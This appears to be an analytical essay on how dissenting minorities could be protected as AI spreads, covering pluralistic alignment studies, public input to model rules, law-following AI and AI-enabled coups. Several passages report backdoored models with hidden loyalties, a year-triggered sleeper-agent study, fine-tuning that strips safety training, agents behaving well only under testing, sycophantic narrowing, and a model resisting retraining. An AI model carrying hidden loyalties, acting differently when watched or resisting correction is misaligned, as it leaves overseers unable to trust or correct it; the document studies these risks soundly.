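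Officials can also choose not to enforce a law. Since 1976 the Netherlands has formally tolerated the possession of small amounts of cannabis without legalising it. This closely resembles the period that Schneier thinks reform needs, except that the government announced it. But officials also use discretion for their own purposes, as the American arrest figures suggest, and a dissenting group can't expect much sympathy from police who consider it extremist.

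Juries give the public some of this discretion. In 1670 a London jury refused to convict two Quakers, William Penn and William Mead, who had preached in the street after officials locked their meeting house. The court held the jurors for two nights without food, then fined them and imprisoned those who would not pay. One of them, Edward Bushell, appealed to another court, which ruled that judges can't punish jurors for their verdict.

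Juries protect a minority better when verdicts must be unanimous. If 5% of the public would refuse to convict, a randomly chosen jury of twelve has a 46% chance of including at least one of them, who could then block a conviction. England has allowed verdicts of ten to two since 1967, so a defendant there needs three such jurors, and the chance of getting them is about 2%. New moral movements usually have the support of less than 1% of the public, and even at 1% the chance of getting one sympathetic juror is just 11%. Juries have also let cruelty go unpunished, as in 1955, when an all-white jury in Mississippi acquitted the men who killed Emmett Till, a Black fourteen-year-old.

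Fines that a machine issues by post don't go before a jury. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used computers to estimate welfare recipients' earnings and demanded money from them. It unlawfully claimed about 1.76 billion Australian dollars from some 433,000 people, who had to prove that they did not owe it. EU data protection law gives people a right not to face important decisions made by a machine alone, but governments can pass laws that create exceptions. In September 2026, California adopted a rule that prohibits employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). The rule doesn't limit fines by the state.

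Requiring a human signature would not achieve much by itself, because an official who signs 500 penalties in an eight-hour day spends less than a minute on each. A stronger rule would set a minimum amount of an official's time per penalty, such as one hour. A force of 1,000 officials who each worked 1,600 hours a year could then punish at most 1.6 million offences, and would have to choose which ones. Governments once had to make such choices because enforcement took so much staff time, and the rule would deliberately restore that constraint. It would also let some real offenders go unpunished, so a legislature might exempt violent crimes.

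Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, propose a constitutional right to refuse. Drawing on early modern Protestant political thought, they argue that the people and their representative institutions must authorise any algorithm that exercises public power. Local bodies such as tribal governments and tenant councils could reject such systems within their own areas. Individuals could resist systems that impose moral assumptions on them while claiming to be neutral, and could do so on the basis of a credible threat of interference, without having to prove harm.

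The proposal would give dissenters grounds to object before being penalised, which Robodebt's victims lacked. Its breadth is a problem, because almost any public decision rests on some moral assumption. A tax evader could claim the same right as a pacifist, and judges would have to decide whose conscience counted. The local veto seems more workable because it only requires a council to vote, but a council might use it to block a system that protected local minorities.

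### Channels under a dominant power

None of these channels works against a ruler whom nobody can challenge. The ruler can ignore petitions, handpick the citizens in a sample and cancel a vote. Even Swiss voters depend on parliament to carry out their decisions. In 2014 they approved an initiative to limit immigration with quotas, but parliament later passed a much milder law to avoid breaking the country's agreements with the EU.

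Most of the protections work only when power is divided among rivals. The gag rule fell because northern voters could punish their representatives. The FCC had to reconsider public safety because a court could order it to, and Bushell went free because one court could overrule another. Limits on automated penalties likewise need a court that can cancel the fines and officials who will obey it. Otherwise, the limits depend on the ruler's consent.

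A dominant ruler might still keep a petition system because complaints reveal which local officials are corrupt or incompetent. In an experiment published in 2016, Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu sent requests for help with welfare payments to 2,103 Chinese county governments through official websites. About a third responded to an ordinary request, and noticeably more responded when the request threatened collective action or a complaint to higher officials. Cheap AI surveillance could remove local officials' fear of collective action, leaving petitioners to rely on higher officials, who answer to the ruler. Those officials might still want to hear about a missing welfare payment, but they would have much less reason to consider an argument that the ruler was doing something wrong.

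## Pluralism in AI systems and in who governs them

Dissenters also have to reach ordinary people, many of whom now ask chatbots moral and political questions. Proposals for pluralism in AI call for AI systems to present many moral views and for many parties to decide how those systems behave. Either goal can be met without the other. A company could decide in private that its model should describe every view, and a public vote could choose a model that presents only the majority's view.

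### Three kinds of pluralistic model

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to represent or serve many differing moral views instead of a single averaged one. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, defined three versions of it:

- *Overton pluralism*: the model gives every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
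- *Steerable pluralism*: the model answers faithfully from whatever perspective someone requests, such as a Catholic or a utilitarian one.
- *Distributional pluralism*: the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would give it.

Developers usually train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which treats disagreement between raters as noise around an average. Sorensen and colleagues tested whether this training makes a model's answers less like a population's by comparing the two on survey questions. They used a distance that is 0 when both sets of answers have the same proportions and 1 when they don't overlap at all. After the training, the distance from American respondents rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma. It also rose in nearly every other comparison, though the models are now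 old and the questions were multiple-choice.

### Four people in a hundred

Suppose that 4 people in a hundred think it is wrong to kill animals for food, and someone asks a chatbot about it.

| How the developer built the system | When the dissenting view appears | What a user must do to see it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained towards the majority answer | Never | Nothing would work |
| Distributional | In 4% of answers | Ask many times |
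| Steerable | When someone requests it and the developer allows it | Know that the view exists |
| Overton | In every answer if it counts as reasonable, otherwise never | Ask once |

A user who gets ten independent answers from the distributional system has about a 34% chance (1 − 0.96^10) of seeing the view at least once. A 95% chance would take 74 answers, and hardly anyone asks the same moral question that often. But if a million people each ask once, about 40,000 of them will see the view. That is about half the number of publications that the abolition society issued in its first year, and the dissenters pay nothing. Newer movements gain much less. The view of a group of fifty in a city of a million would appear in one answer in 20,000, so a million questions would bring it to about fifty people.

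The steerable system mainly helps people who already know what to ask for. Baccarini and Perhat's Meliha, who has never heard that anyone lives differently, could not request another way of life. Developers' training also limits which requests work. *POW* (2025) found that models told to adopt extreme political positions did not stay faithful to those roles, and used this to map the views each model would express.

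Whether the Overton system shows the dissenting view depends on how "reasonable" is defined. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". Developers may add other restrictions, for instance for safety. One way to apply the definition is to poll people and set a minimum level of support. The view of our four people would appear in every answer if the minimum were 3%, but would be left out if it were 5%. The view could still qualify through evidence, but people who disagree about a moral question often disagree about what counts as evidence.

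The roadmap's definition of a "correct" answer is a bigger problem for moral dissenters. An answer counts as correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. A system using this definition might therefore treat a moral opinion as settled fact if 96 people in a hundred agreed with it. In Britain in 1750, such a system could have treated the slave trade as acceptable and left out Quaker objections. Developers could avoid this by using the agreement test only for factual questions, but they would then have to decide which questions are factual.

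An Overton system can also mislead by presenting a rare view and a common one as if they had equal support. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has. This would be honest, but readers who learn that only 4% of people hold a view may dismiss it before considering the reasons for it.

### Who sets the filter

Someone has to decide how much a small group's dissatisfaction counts. Sorensen and colleagues describe a "jury" method, in which developers estimate how each member of a chosen group would rate an answer, then combine the ratings by an explicit rule. Suppose 96 people would rate a one-sided answer 1 and four dissenters would rate it 0.2, while all 100 would rate a balanced answer 0.9. The one-sided answer has the higher average, about 0.97 to 0.9, but the balanced answer has the higher lowest rating, 0.9 to 0.2. Choosing by lowest rating would give the same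 protection to four people who wanted to bring back slavery, so the choice of rule is a political decision.

At present, companies make most of these decisions. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) argues that the documents setting out their models' values still describe one universal profile, designed by an exclusive group inside a single organisation. Surveys could move the decision outside the company, but someone would still choose whom to survey. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) shows that a correct total can also hide errors about particular groups. In its example, two groups are equally large, and 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. If a model attributes each group's opinions to the other, it still reports correctly that half of all people prefer A, so a developer who checked only the total would find no error.

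Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works and found 29 that specified both a kind of pluralism and a group of real people to measure it against. None of those on Overton pluralism used a particular country or subgroup as its reference, so none of the 29 tested whether a model covers the range of opinion within a minority. That range matters because minorities disagree among themselves. In 1758, for example, Quaker leaders were still urging their members to give up slave trading.

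*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating a population's opinions without surveying it. The method defines groups using public statistics on features such as age, gender, religion and education. A language model then writes several perspectives for each group and predicts how someone with each perspective would answer. The averaged predictions were 8–26% closer to real survey results than those of an earlier method. Giving every group equal weight worked best, which is encouraging for small groups. But members of a new moral movement may not share a distinctive age, religion or education, and their view can enter the estimate only if the language model generates it.

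### How many views current models represent

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 1,208 Americans, chosen to resemble the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party, how well models represented their views. Each participant wrote short opinions on three of 60 questions, rated how well eight models' answers represented each opinion, and voted on other participants' statements. The researchers used the votes to group participants by viewpoint. A model counted as covering a viewpoint if the people who held it rated its answer at least 4 out of 5 on average.

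On a question about gun control, for example, the participants held six different viewpoints. An answer that represented only two of them, the largest (held by 61%) and a mixed position (5%), would score 0.33. Across all questions, the eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41, where 1 would mean that the holders of every viewpoint felt represented.

About sixty people answered each question, so a view that 4% of Americans hold would have had two or three supporters, and the fifty opponents of slaughter would almost certainly have had none. The benchmark therefore measures how well models treat fairly large minorities. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, predict the ratings, so that developers could test models cheaply. Its predictions mostly preserved the ranking, but they gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a score of 0.33, compared with 0.23 from people's ratings,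 which moved it from near the bottom to near the top. A developer who relied on such predictions could think that minorities felt represented when they did not.

Models also seem to give narrower answers to people who reveal their opinions. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with the range of claims that people made in real online discussions, and found that the models covered fewer of those claims once a user stated a belief. This tendency to please makes moral mistakes harder to correct, because the people who most need to hear a dissenting view are those who have just expressed the opposite one.

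Both problems may be technically solvable. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to give several perspectives in one answer, without a separate model for each community. But a company would have to choose to train its models this way.

### Feedback between models and beliefs

A model that represents many views today could still help reduce their number. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that models learn people's beliefs from data, repeat those beliefs to users, and then learn again from the users they have influenced. They think this loop could make beliefs less diverse and eventually lock in false ones.

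Their mathematical model has one AI adviser and many users, who all try to estimate an unknown quantity. Users make imperfect measurements and tell the adviser their current estimates. The adviser combines these estimates and sends the result back. Users treat the result as independent evidence, although it includes their own earlier estimates, so they count those estimates twice.

Whether the error grows depends on how much the adviser and its users trust each other. Suppose each of 100 users gives the adviser's stated confidence a weight of 0.1, and the adviser gives each of theirs the same weight. One unit of confidence from the adviser adds 0.1 to each user, and the users together send back 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 unit. If both weights are 0.11, they send back 1.21 units, and the confidence grows with each exchange. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group becomes certain of a false answer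 if the amount sent back is above 1 unit, and finds the true one if it is 1 or below.

People who don't rely on the adviser reduce this feedback for everyone else. If 20 of the 100 users ignored it, the other 80 would send back only 80 × 0.11 × 0.11 = 0.97 units, and the group would find the truth. This is a reason to protect independent thinkers even when they are wrong. But the model assumes that users never talk to one another and that the question has a correct numerical answer. Qiu and colleagues point out that people may trust each opinion less as a group grows, so millions of users would not necessarily produce lock-in.

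In one simulation, 100 copies of a small language model played people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. The same model also played an "authority" that summarised their opinions and reported the summary back to them. On all four topics, including population decline and American campaign finance, opinions ended up close together near one extreme. This shows that such a feedback loop can, in principle, narrow the range of opinion. But the simulated people were instructed to consult the authority and update their views, and they received no new evidence, whereas real people often ignore advice.

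The third part of the study used records of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT over a year. The researchers extracted the concepts that users mentioned, arranged them in a tree by similarity, and measured how widely they spread across it, focusing on the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion. These concepts became less diverse during the year in conversations with GPT-4 but more diverse in those with GPT-3.5. The trend in diversity turned downward at each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed towards a loss of diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

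Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence. A new version might attract different uses, and the concepts people mention to a chatbot may not reflect their beliefs. Someone who starts using it for tax returns will discuss fewer moral ideas even if their moral beliefs haven't changed. As a next step, they propose a randomised experiment, which companies with their own chatbots could run most easily.

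The feedback can also happen without users, when developers train new models on text from older ones. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) argues that this would make already dominant views even more over-represented. But the drift doesn't always favour the majority. The paper cites an experiment in which GPT-2, repeatedly retrained on a balanced set of American media, came to favour right-leaning outlets.

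### Asking the public

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on written principles, and in 2023 it tried letting the public write some. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, it invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in tests than one trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well at language and mathematics. In 2024 Anthropic added a principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for Claude 3.

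OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to experiment with democratic ways of setting rules for AI. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to judge possible answers to contested questions, and compared their judgments with its own published rules. The judgments mostly matched the rules. Where they differed, the company adopted some changes and rejected others. For instance, participants were more willing than OpenAI to let its models write political messages aimed at particular groups, but the company kept its restriction.

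That restriction may well be wise, since mass-produced persuasion could drown out small movements. But it shows that OpenAI could overrule the public, as Anthropic could have done. Anthropic's method also worked against small minorities. It kept statements that both of the main opinion groups among its participants supported, so forty people out of a thousand could propose a principle but could not get it adopted. Poole-Dayan and colleagues add that nobody had directly tested whether a model trained on the public's principles represents more viewpoints. Companies could easily improve the process by publishing the rejected proposals and their reasons for rejecting them, so that a minority could return to the argument later.

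### Competing providers

If one company's model leaves out a view, another's might include it, and people can run open-weight models themselves. In Poole-Dayan and colleagues' data, eight models together covered 69% of viewpoints, compared with 39% for the average model. If the models' gaps were unrelated, eight models at 39% each would together cover about 98%, since 0.61^8 is about 2%. So different companies' models tend to miss the same viewpoints. Some of those viewpoints may be hard to satisfy with any answer, but shared training data and methods are probably also a reason. Users would have to consult all eight models to get the 69% coverage.

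Researchers disagree about how alike the models are. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers fell into two main clusters. They list the loss of minority perspectives among the possible consequences. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) repeated the exercise with 15 models and used a language model to label what each answer compared time to. One comparison accounted for 80.5% of the answers, and the rest were spread across many others. That is better for dissenters than two clusters would be, because a persistent user can find the rare answers. Metaphors are a poor guide to moral opinions, though, because developers don't train models to avoid unpopular metaphors.

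### Government neutrality rules

Governments can also tell companies what their models should not favour. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which covers language models that US agencies buy. It requires the models to be truthful and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favour ideological dogmas, and it names diversity, equity and inclusion as one such dogma. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. A company that breaks the terms can lose its contract. Guidance on the order followed in December 2025.

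A good argument for such a rule is that people who depend on a government service can't switch providers, so the state shouldn't buy them a chatbot with a hidden political agenda. The order also leaves room for steerable pluralism, because users can still request a partisan answer. It doesn't apply to what companies sell to the public, although a company might find it easier to build one model for both markets.

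An official definition of neutrality lets the government decide what counts as dogma. In the 1780s, a British government with such a definition could easily have classed abolitionism as partisan and the slave trade as ordinary commerce. Another government might do the reverse. Chinese rules from 2023 openly require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values".

Neutrality can also conflict with showing many views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their scores with separate ratings of political slant and found that models people judged more neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints (a correlation of −0.41), though with only seven models and 15 questions, the pattern could easily be chance. Similarly, Meta says that Llama 4 gives answers with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3, yet Llama 3.3 covered more viewpoints. A bland answer from the political centre can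 seem neutral to both parties while leaving out everyone else. A better rule for dissenters would require companies to disclose their instructions to the model and the views it refuses to express, but would not itself define which views are dogma.

### Audits, appeals and the AI Pluralism Index

Outsiders could also check how companies make these decisions. *Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes the AI Pluralism Index, which scores AI developers on how much the people affected by their systems can shape those systems. It gives equal weight to participation, inclusivity, transparency and accountability, and counts only practices with public evidence. Companies get no credit for a feedback form unless they also record what they did with the feedback, or for an advisory board unless they publish its terms, members and minutes. An outside audit scores higher than a company's own assessment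 if the findings and the company's response are public.

When public documents don't settle every indicator, the index gives a company a range of scores. Suppose a category has ten indicators and public documents settle six of them, with an average score of 0.5. The company scores 0.3 if the other four count as zero and 0.7 if they count as perfect. Mushkani advises governments and other cautious buyers to use the lower figure. If they do, a company gains nothing by hiding its practices. Buyers should also set a minimum for each category, because otherwise good documentation could make up for ignoring the public.

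A company could still earn credit for participation while rejecting everything a minority proposed, because a rejection with reasons counts as a completed response. The European Citizens' Initiative has the same limit. A right to appeal to someone outside the company would go further. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets users of online platforms take a dispute about a deleted post to an independent body, though the platform doesn't have to accept the decision. A sect has no similar way to challenge how a chatbot describes the sect's beliefs.

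### Being represented and having a say

A later paper, *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026), argues that a system can produce diverse answers and still leave the people it affects without influence. It distinguishes outcome pluralism, which concerns a system's outputs, from procedural pluralism, in which affected people have a say over the system's categories, evidence, evaluation and revision.

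One of his examples is a project to generate images of inclusive public spaces. Participants proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, such as safety and comfort. The researchers then collected 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images and used majority votes to turn them into a training signal. People preferred the resulting model's images to the original model's. But many participants had rated some pairs as equal, and a method that needs a winner can't learn from such answers. Those ratings might have meant that the images were equally good, that a picture can't show whether a place is safe, or that people disagreed about what safety is.

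Moral dissenters often dispute the categories used to judge an issue. A chatbot might accurately describe the views of the fifty opponents of slaughter while its developer measures harm to animals only by cage space. Slaughter would then never count as a harm, and the group could complain about a particular answer but not about the measure. If a government used the same measure to write its farm rules, fair descriptions of the group's opinions would achieve little.

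One reply is that if everybody could contest everything, nobody could make necessary rules. Suppose a rule against helping people engineer viruses needs the approval of 100 groups, and each independently has a 99% chance of accepting it. The chance that all of them accept is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so even a sensible rule would probably fail. Developers also have to simplify, because software can't work with 634 separate ideas of a good street. Mushkani accepts this, and considers simplification legitimate if its scope is limited, its reasons are recorded, known disagreement stays visible, and affected people can appeal or seek a revision.

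He also lists a veto among the forms that people's standing might take, along with influence, revision and appeal. These need separate treatment, because a veto for every group would block the virus rule, while a right to appeal need not delay it if the rule stays in force during the appeal. Dissenters usually need the right to reopen a question more than the power to stop a decision. The abolitionists, for example, lost in 1791 but could try again in 1792.

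### Pluralism under concentrated power

Pluralistic design does not by itself protect an AI system from a dominant power. If one ruler controlled every advanced model, that ruler would also decide which views count as "reasonable", which requests are permitted and which population's opinions the models should match. A distributional system would be especially easy to misuse, because the ruler could use AI to change people's opinions and then claim that the system faithfully reflected them. People who had already saved an open-weight model could keep using it, but it would gradually become outdated.

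Public input exercises depend on the company's consent. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, each decided which results to adopt. Competition adds some protection if customers would leave a company that ignored the public, but probably not for a view that few customers share. Neutrality rules depend on the consent of whoever runs the government, and a ruler could use them to suppress dissent. The Pluralism Index depends on buyers who can choose another supplier, and appeals depend on a court or regulator that the company has to obey.

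Competing AI providers must differ from one another to leave room for minority views. Eight companies that train on similar data, or that all want the same government contracts, might leave out the same minority. Governments could support differences by funding a few public models under separate control, for example through universities in different countries. Each model's operator could choose its own filter and publish the views it excluded. A dissenting group left out of one model could then still appear in another.

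## Protections that AI systems themselves enforce

A chatbot could describe a dissenting group's beliefs fairly while another copy of the same model helped the police find the group's members. The group would be safer if the model refused such orders. Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and some regimes have fallen when those people refused. On 11 March 1917 troops in Petrograd fired on demonstrators. The next morning soldiers of the Volynsky regiment refused to go out again, other regiments joined them, and on 15 March the tsar abdicated. In August 1991 a KGB commando unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed after three days.

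A single refusal is rarely enough to stop an order from being carried out. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, a general commanding one of the armies near Beijing, refused to lead it against the protesters there. The government found other commanders, whose troops cleared the streets on the night of 3 June and killed at least several hundred people. A court sentenced Xu to five years in prison.

Suppose a ruler orders ten units to clear a square, and the operation fails if at least three refuse. Each commander, human or AI, has a 30% chance of refusing.

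| Who commands the ten units | Chance that at least three units refuse |
| --- | --- |
| Ten people who decide independently | 62% |
| Ten copies of one AI model | 30% |
| Models from three developers, with four, three and three units | 66% |

Copies of one model all obey or all refuse. With three developers, a refusal by any one model removes at least three units. The table assumes that the people decide independently, and that the three models do too. Real soldiers influence each other, which is how the Petrograd mutiny spread, and models from different companies tend to miss the same viewpoints, so they might also obey the same bad orders. Developers can also change the 30% refusal rate for AI commanders. A developer could train a model to refuse 99% of orders to attack peaceful protesters, which would protect the protesters better than any human army has, or train it to refuse none.

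### Loyal machines and hidden loyalties

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how AI could let a small group seize power. For example, a head of state could commission military and police AI that obeys him personally. In many countries soldiers and officials swear to uphold the constitution, and some take that oath seriously, but an AI model's loyalties depend on its training.

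Another danger is that an engineer or a foreign spy might give a model a hidden loyalty, training it to behave normally in every test but serve one person when the time came. Evan Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that similar hidden behaviour can survive ordinary safety training. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. If a model with a hidden loyalty helped build later models, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

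A few people might also have exclusive access to the most capable systems for a while. With millions of copies working on strategy, hacking and weapons, they could prepare a coup before anyone else knew these abilities existed.

To address these dangers, Forethought recommends that developers train models to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and test whether they do. Developers should also secure the models so well that even senior executives have only limited access. Armies should buy AI from several developers, more than one branch of government should oversee it, and companies should disclose enough for outsiders to notice trouble.

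These measures would also make it harder for an elected government to turn on a minority, but a rule against coups would not cover every such case. A government already in office can silence a sect by passing a law against it or quietly breaking a law that protects it.

### Law-following AI

A broader rule would have AI systems refuse any seriously illegal order. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that legislatures put legal duties directly on AI agents, meaning systems that can do whatever a human expert can do at a computer. Developers would have to build agents that refuse to break the law even when their owners tell them to.

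They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their owners and obey the law only when breaking it would probably get their owners into trouble. In the earlier example of a ruler and two groups, a henchman would make the same calculation as the ruler and so give group B no extra protection. A law-following agent would refuse to abuse B even when the ruler would gain from it.

Existing law restrains officials partly by making them fear personal consequences, and AI systems have no such fear. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prisoner who needs a daily dose of medicine to avoid permanent damage to his eyesight. After he insults a guard, the warden forges a doctor's note to stop the doses. In the United States, the prisoner could sue the warden, and the state would probably pay the damages. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner might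 have nobody to sue, because the statute that allows such lawsuits covers only "persons", the medical staff would have been deceived, and the state itself may be immune.

One proposal would require proof that an AI agent follows the law before a government gives it sensitive work. Courts could also cancel official orders that came from an AI henchman willing to break the law, and governments' own agents could refuse to deal with unverified agents. Chips could be built not to run uncertified agents. This would be very effective but would make whoever issues the certificates extremely powerful, and a dissenting group's homemade agent might not get one.

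Some compulsion seems necessary. O'Keefe and colleagues expect there may be a market for AI henchmen. An earlier paper predicted that society would reject autonomous agents without a credible way to make them safe, but *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that this has not happened.

The proposal leaves open which laws an AI agent must obey. O'Keefe and colleagues care much more about agents obeying the constitution and laws against murder than laws against jaywalking, and think that obeying literally every law may be too burdensome. When the law is unclear, an agent might predict what a court would decide, ignoring the chance that it could bribe the judge, hide the evidence or obtain a pardon. But courts never rule on some limits on the executive. In the United States, the president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, and it is unclear whether an agent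 could reject one.

A single judge could also change how every law-following agent behaves. The paper suggests having three judges, drawn at random from around the country, hear these disputes first. This would also help dissenters, because the government could not choose a friendly court.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical evaluation of the proposal, warns that an agent might obey the law during testing and break it once oversight weakened. The prisoner would then still have no medicine, even though the government had a certificate of the agent's compliance.

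### Anthropic's constitution and the Pentagon

Developers already give their models rules about power. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, which it uses to train its Claude models. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have needed. Claude should refuse to take part, even if Anthropic gives the order, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

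To judge whether a bid for power is legitimate, Claude is supposed to consider whether the person is gaining power by a fair process or by fraud and coercion, whether courts, elections or a free press can still check them, and whether they are acting openly. It should value such checks even where no law requires them. If Claude is persuaded that helping one group gain enormous power would be good, it should suspect that someone has manipulated it. The constitution covers Anthropic's general models, but the company says it also trains some specialised models that don't fully fit it.

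A dispute in early 2026 tested limits of this kind in a contract rather than in a model. The US Department of Defense, which used Claude, wanted Anthropic to allow any lawful use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would not drop two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department and said that it also ruled out mass domestic surveillance. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related measure while it considered the case.

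The department said that it had no interest in illegal surveillance and that a private company should not decide how the military uses its tools. That is a reasonable position for an elected government. Amodei answered that the law had fallen behind. Officials can buy records of people's movements and web browsing from data brokers without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI could combine them into a detailed account of anyone's life.

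If Amodei was right that the law did not forbid the work, a law-following AI would have done it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) describes how an act that is harmless when a person does it can be damaging when an AI system does it at superhuman speed and scale. A detective who reads one suspect's purchased records does little harm, but a system that reads everyone's could have found the organisers of the 1792 petitions in an afternoon.

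In this dispute, the government also punished the company that refused, and it had another supplier the same day, as the Chinese government had other generals when Xu refused. When a government buys from several developers, it is less likely that all of them will obey, but each is easier to replace.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does not settle such disputes. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding", so it legally binds nobody, including the president. An auditor might discover a hidden loyalty if it looked for one, but no court could make the company act on the finding.

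### When the law itself is wrong

Rulers can also write the laws that law-following AI would obey. On 23 March 1933 the German parliament voted by 444 to 94 to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it, even laws that departed from the constitution. The Communist deputies were already in prison or in hiding, and storm troopers stood in the hall. An AI clerk that acted on its predictions of German court rulings would have carried out most of what followed, because the courts did too. Giving the constitution priority over ordinary laws would have helped only while an independent court was willing to enforce that priority.

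An AI system that always follows the law can hinder moral reform. Under the Fugitive Slave Act, a law-following assistant in 1850 would have refused to find a safe house for someone escaping from slavery. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop, and they don't think an agent should avoid every legal risk.

Governments could make an AI agent's duty to obey the law depend on its power. Agents that can arrest, fine or spy on people would have to follow the law strictly, and O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for requiring this is strongest for such agents. A private assistant would refuse to help with violence, fraud and similar harms, but it would help its user organise a banned march, and the user would risk the fine.

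An AI assistant harms a dissenter much less by refusing to help than by reporting them. If it won't lay out an illegal leaflet, the group loses an afternoon doing the work itself, but if it informs the police, people may be jailed. A rule that private assistants may refuse but may not inform would keep much of the room for disobedience that existed before AI. It would also shield some real criminals, so a legislature might make exceptions for threats to life.

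Anthropic's test of legitimacy deals with bad laws better than a duty to obey the law, because a seizure of power can fail the test even if a parliament approved it. But a company wrote the test and decides how to train models on it. O'Keefe and colleagues regard laws as a more legitimate source of rules for AI because democratic legislatures enact them, but that advantage is greatest in countries where dissenters have the least to fear.

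### Whoever can retrain the guard

Further training can remove an AI system's refusals. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. Companies can screen the data customers use for such training, but screening doesn't restrain the companies themselves or a government that takes their models.

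A model could resist retraining, but that would create a worse danger if its values were mistaken. Anthropic asks Claude to behave like a conscientious objector. Claude may decline to take part in something, even if Anthropic asks it to, but it may not lie, sabotage work or copy itself elsewhere to escape correction. Anthropic's reason is that nobody can yet verify whether a model's judgment is good enough to justify defying its overseers. That seems right for now, but it means a ruler who controlled the company could have the model retrained and then repeat the order it had refused.

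Several bodies could instead share the power to retrain an AI system. Suppose five bodies each hold a key, any three can authorise a change, and a ruler has an independent 20% chance of getting each one to comply. The ruler then has about a 6% chance of getting enough keys. Requiring four keys lowers this to 0.7%, but then any two bodies could block the repair of a dangerous fault. If one party appointed all five bodies, the number of keys would make no difference. The processors in police robots could also sign a statement of the software they are running, which would show the keyholders that the robots still used the approved version.

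### An AI-enforced constitution

Some writers have considered a system that no later owner could change. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill imagines one dominant power after the arrival of AGI, such as a single country, a company or a world government, that wants to keep a constitution for ever. It could do so in four steps:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution, however complicated, and to have enforcing it as its goal.
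2. It gives the AGI the means to enforce it. The AGI might run the country itself, or every military and police robot might obey the constitution, stop people from building disloyal robots, and ask the AGI when the text was unclear.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident or attack destroys them all.
4. It regularly restarts the original version to check whether the working systems, which change as they learn, still have their original goals.

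MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, rather than relying on the Supreme Court.

*AGI and Lock-in* describes how the institution could keep the enforcers' values from drifting by restarting several original copies, telling them about a new case in different ways, letting them discuss it and taking a majority vote. If each of five copies has an independent 10% chance of misjudging a case, the majority is wrong only about 0.9% of the time. A vote doesn't help when one misleading argument convinces all five.

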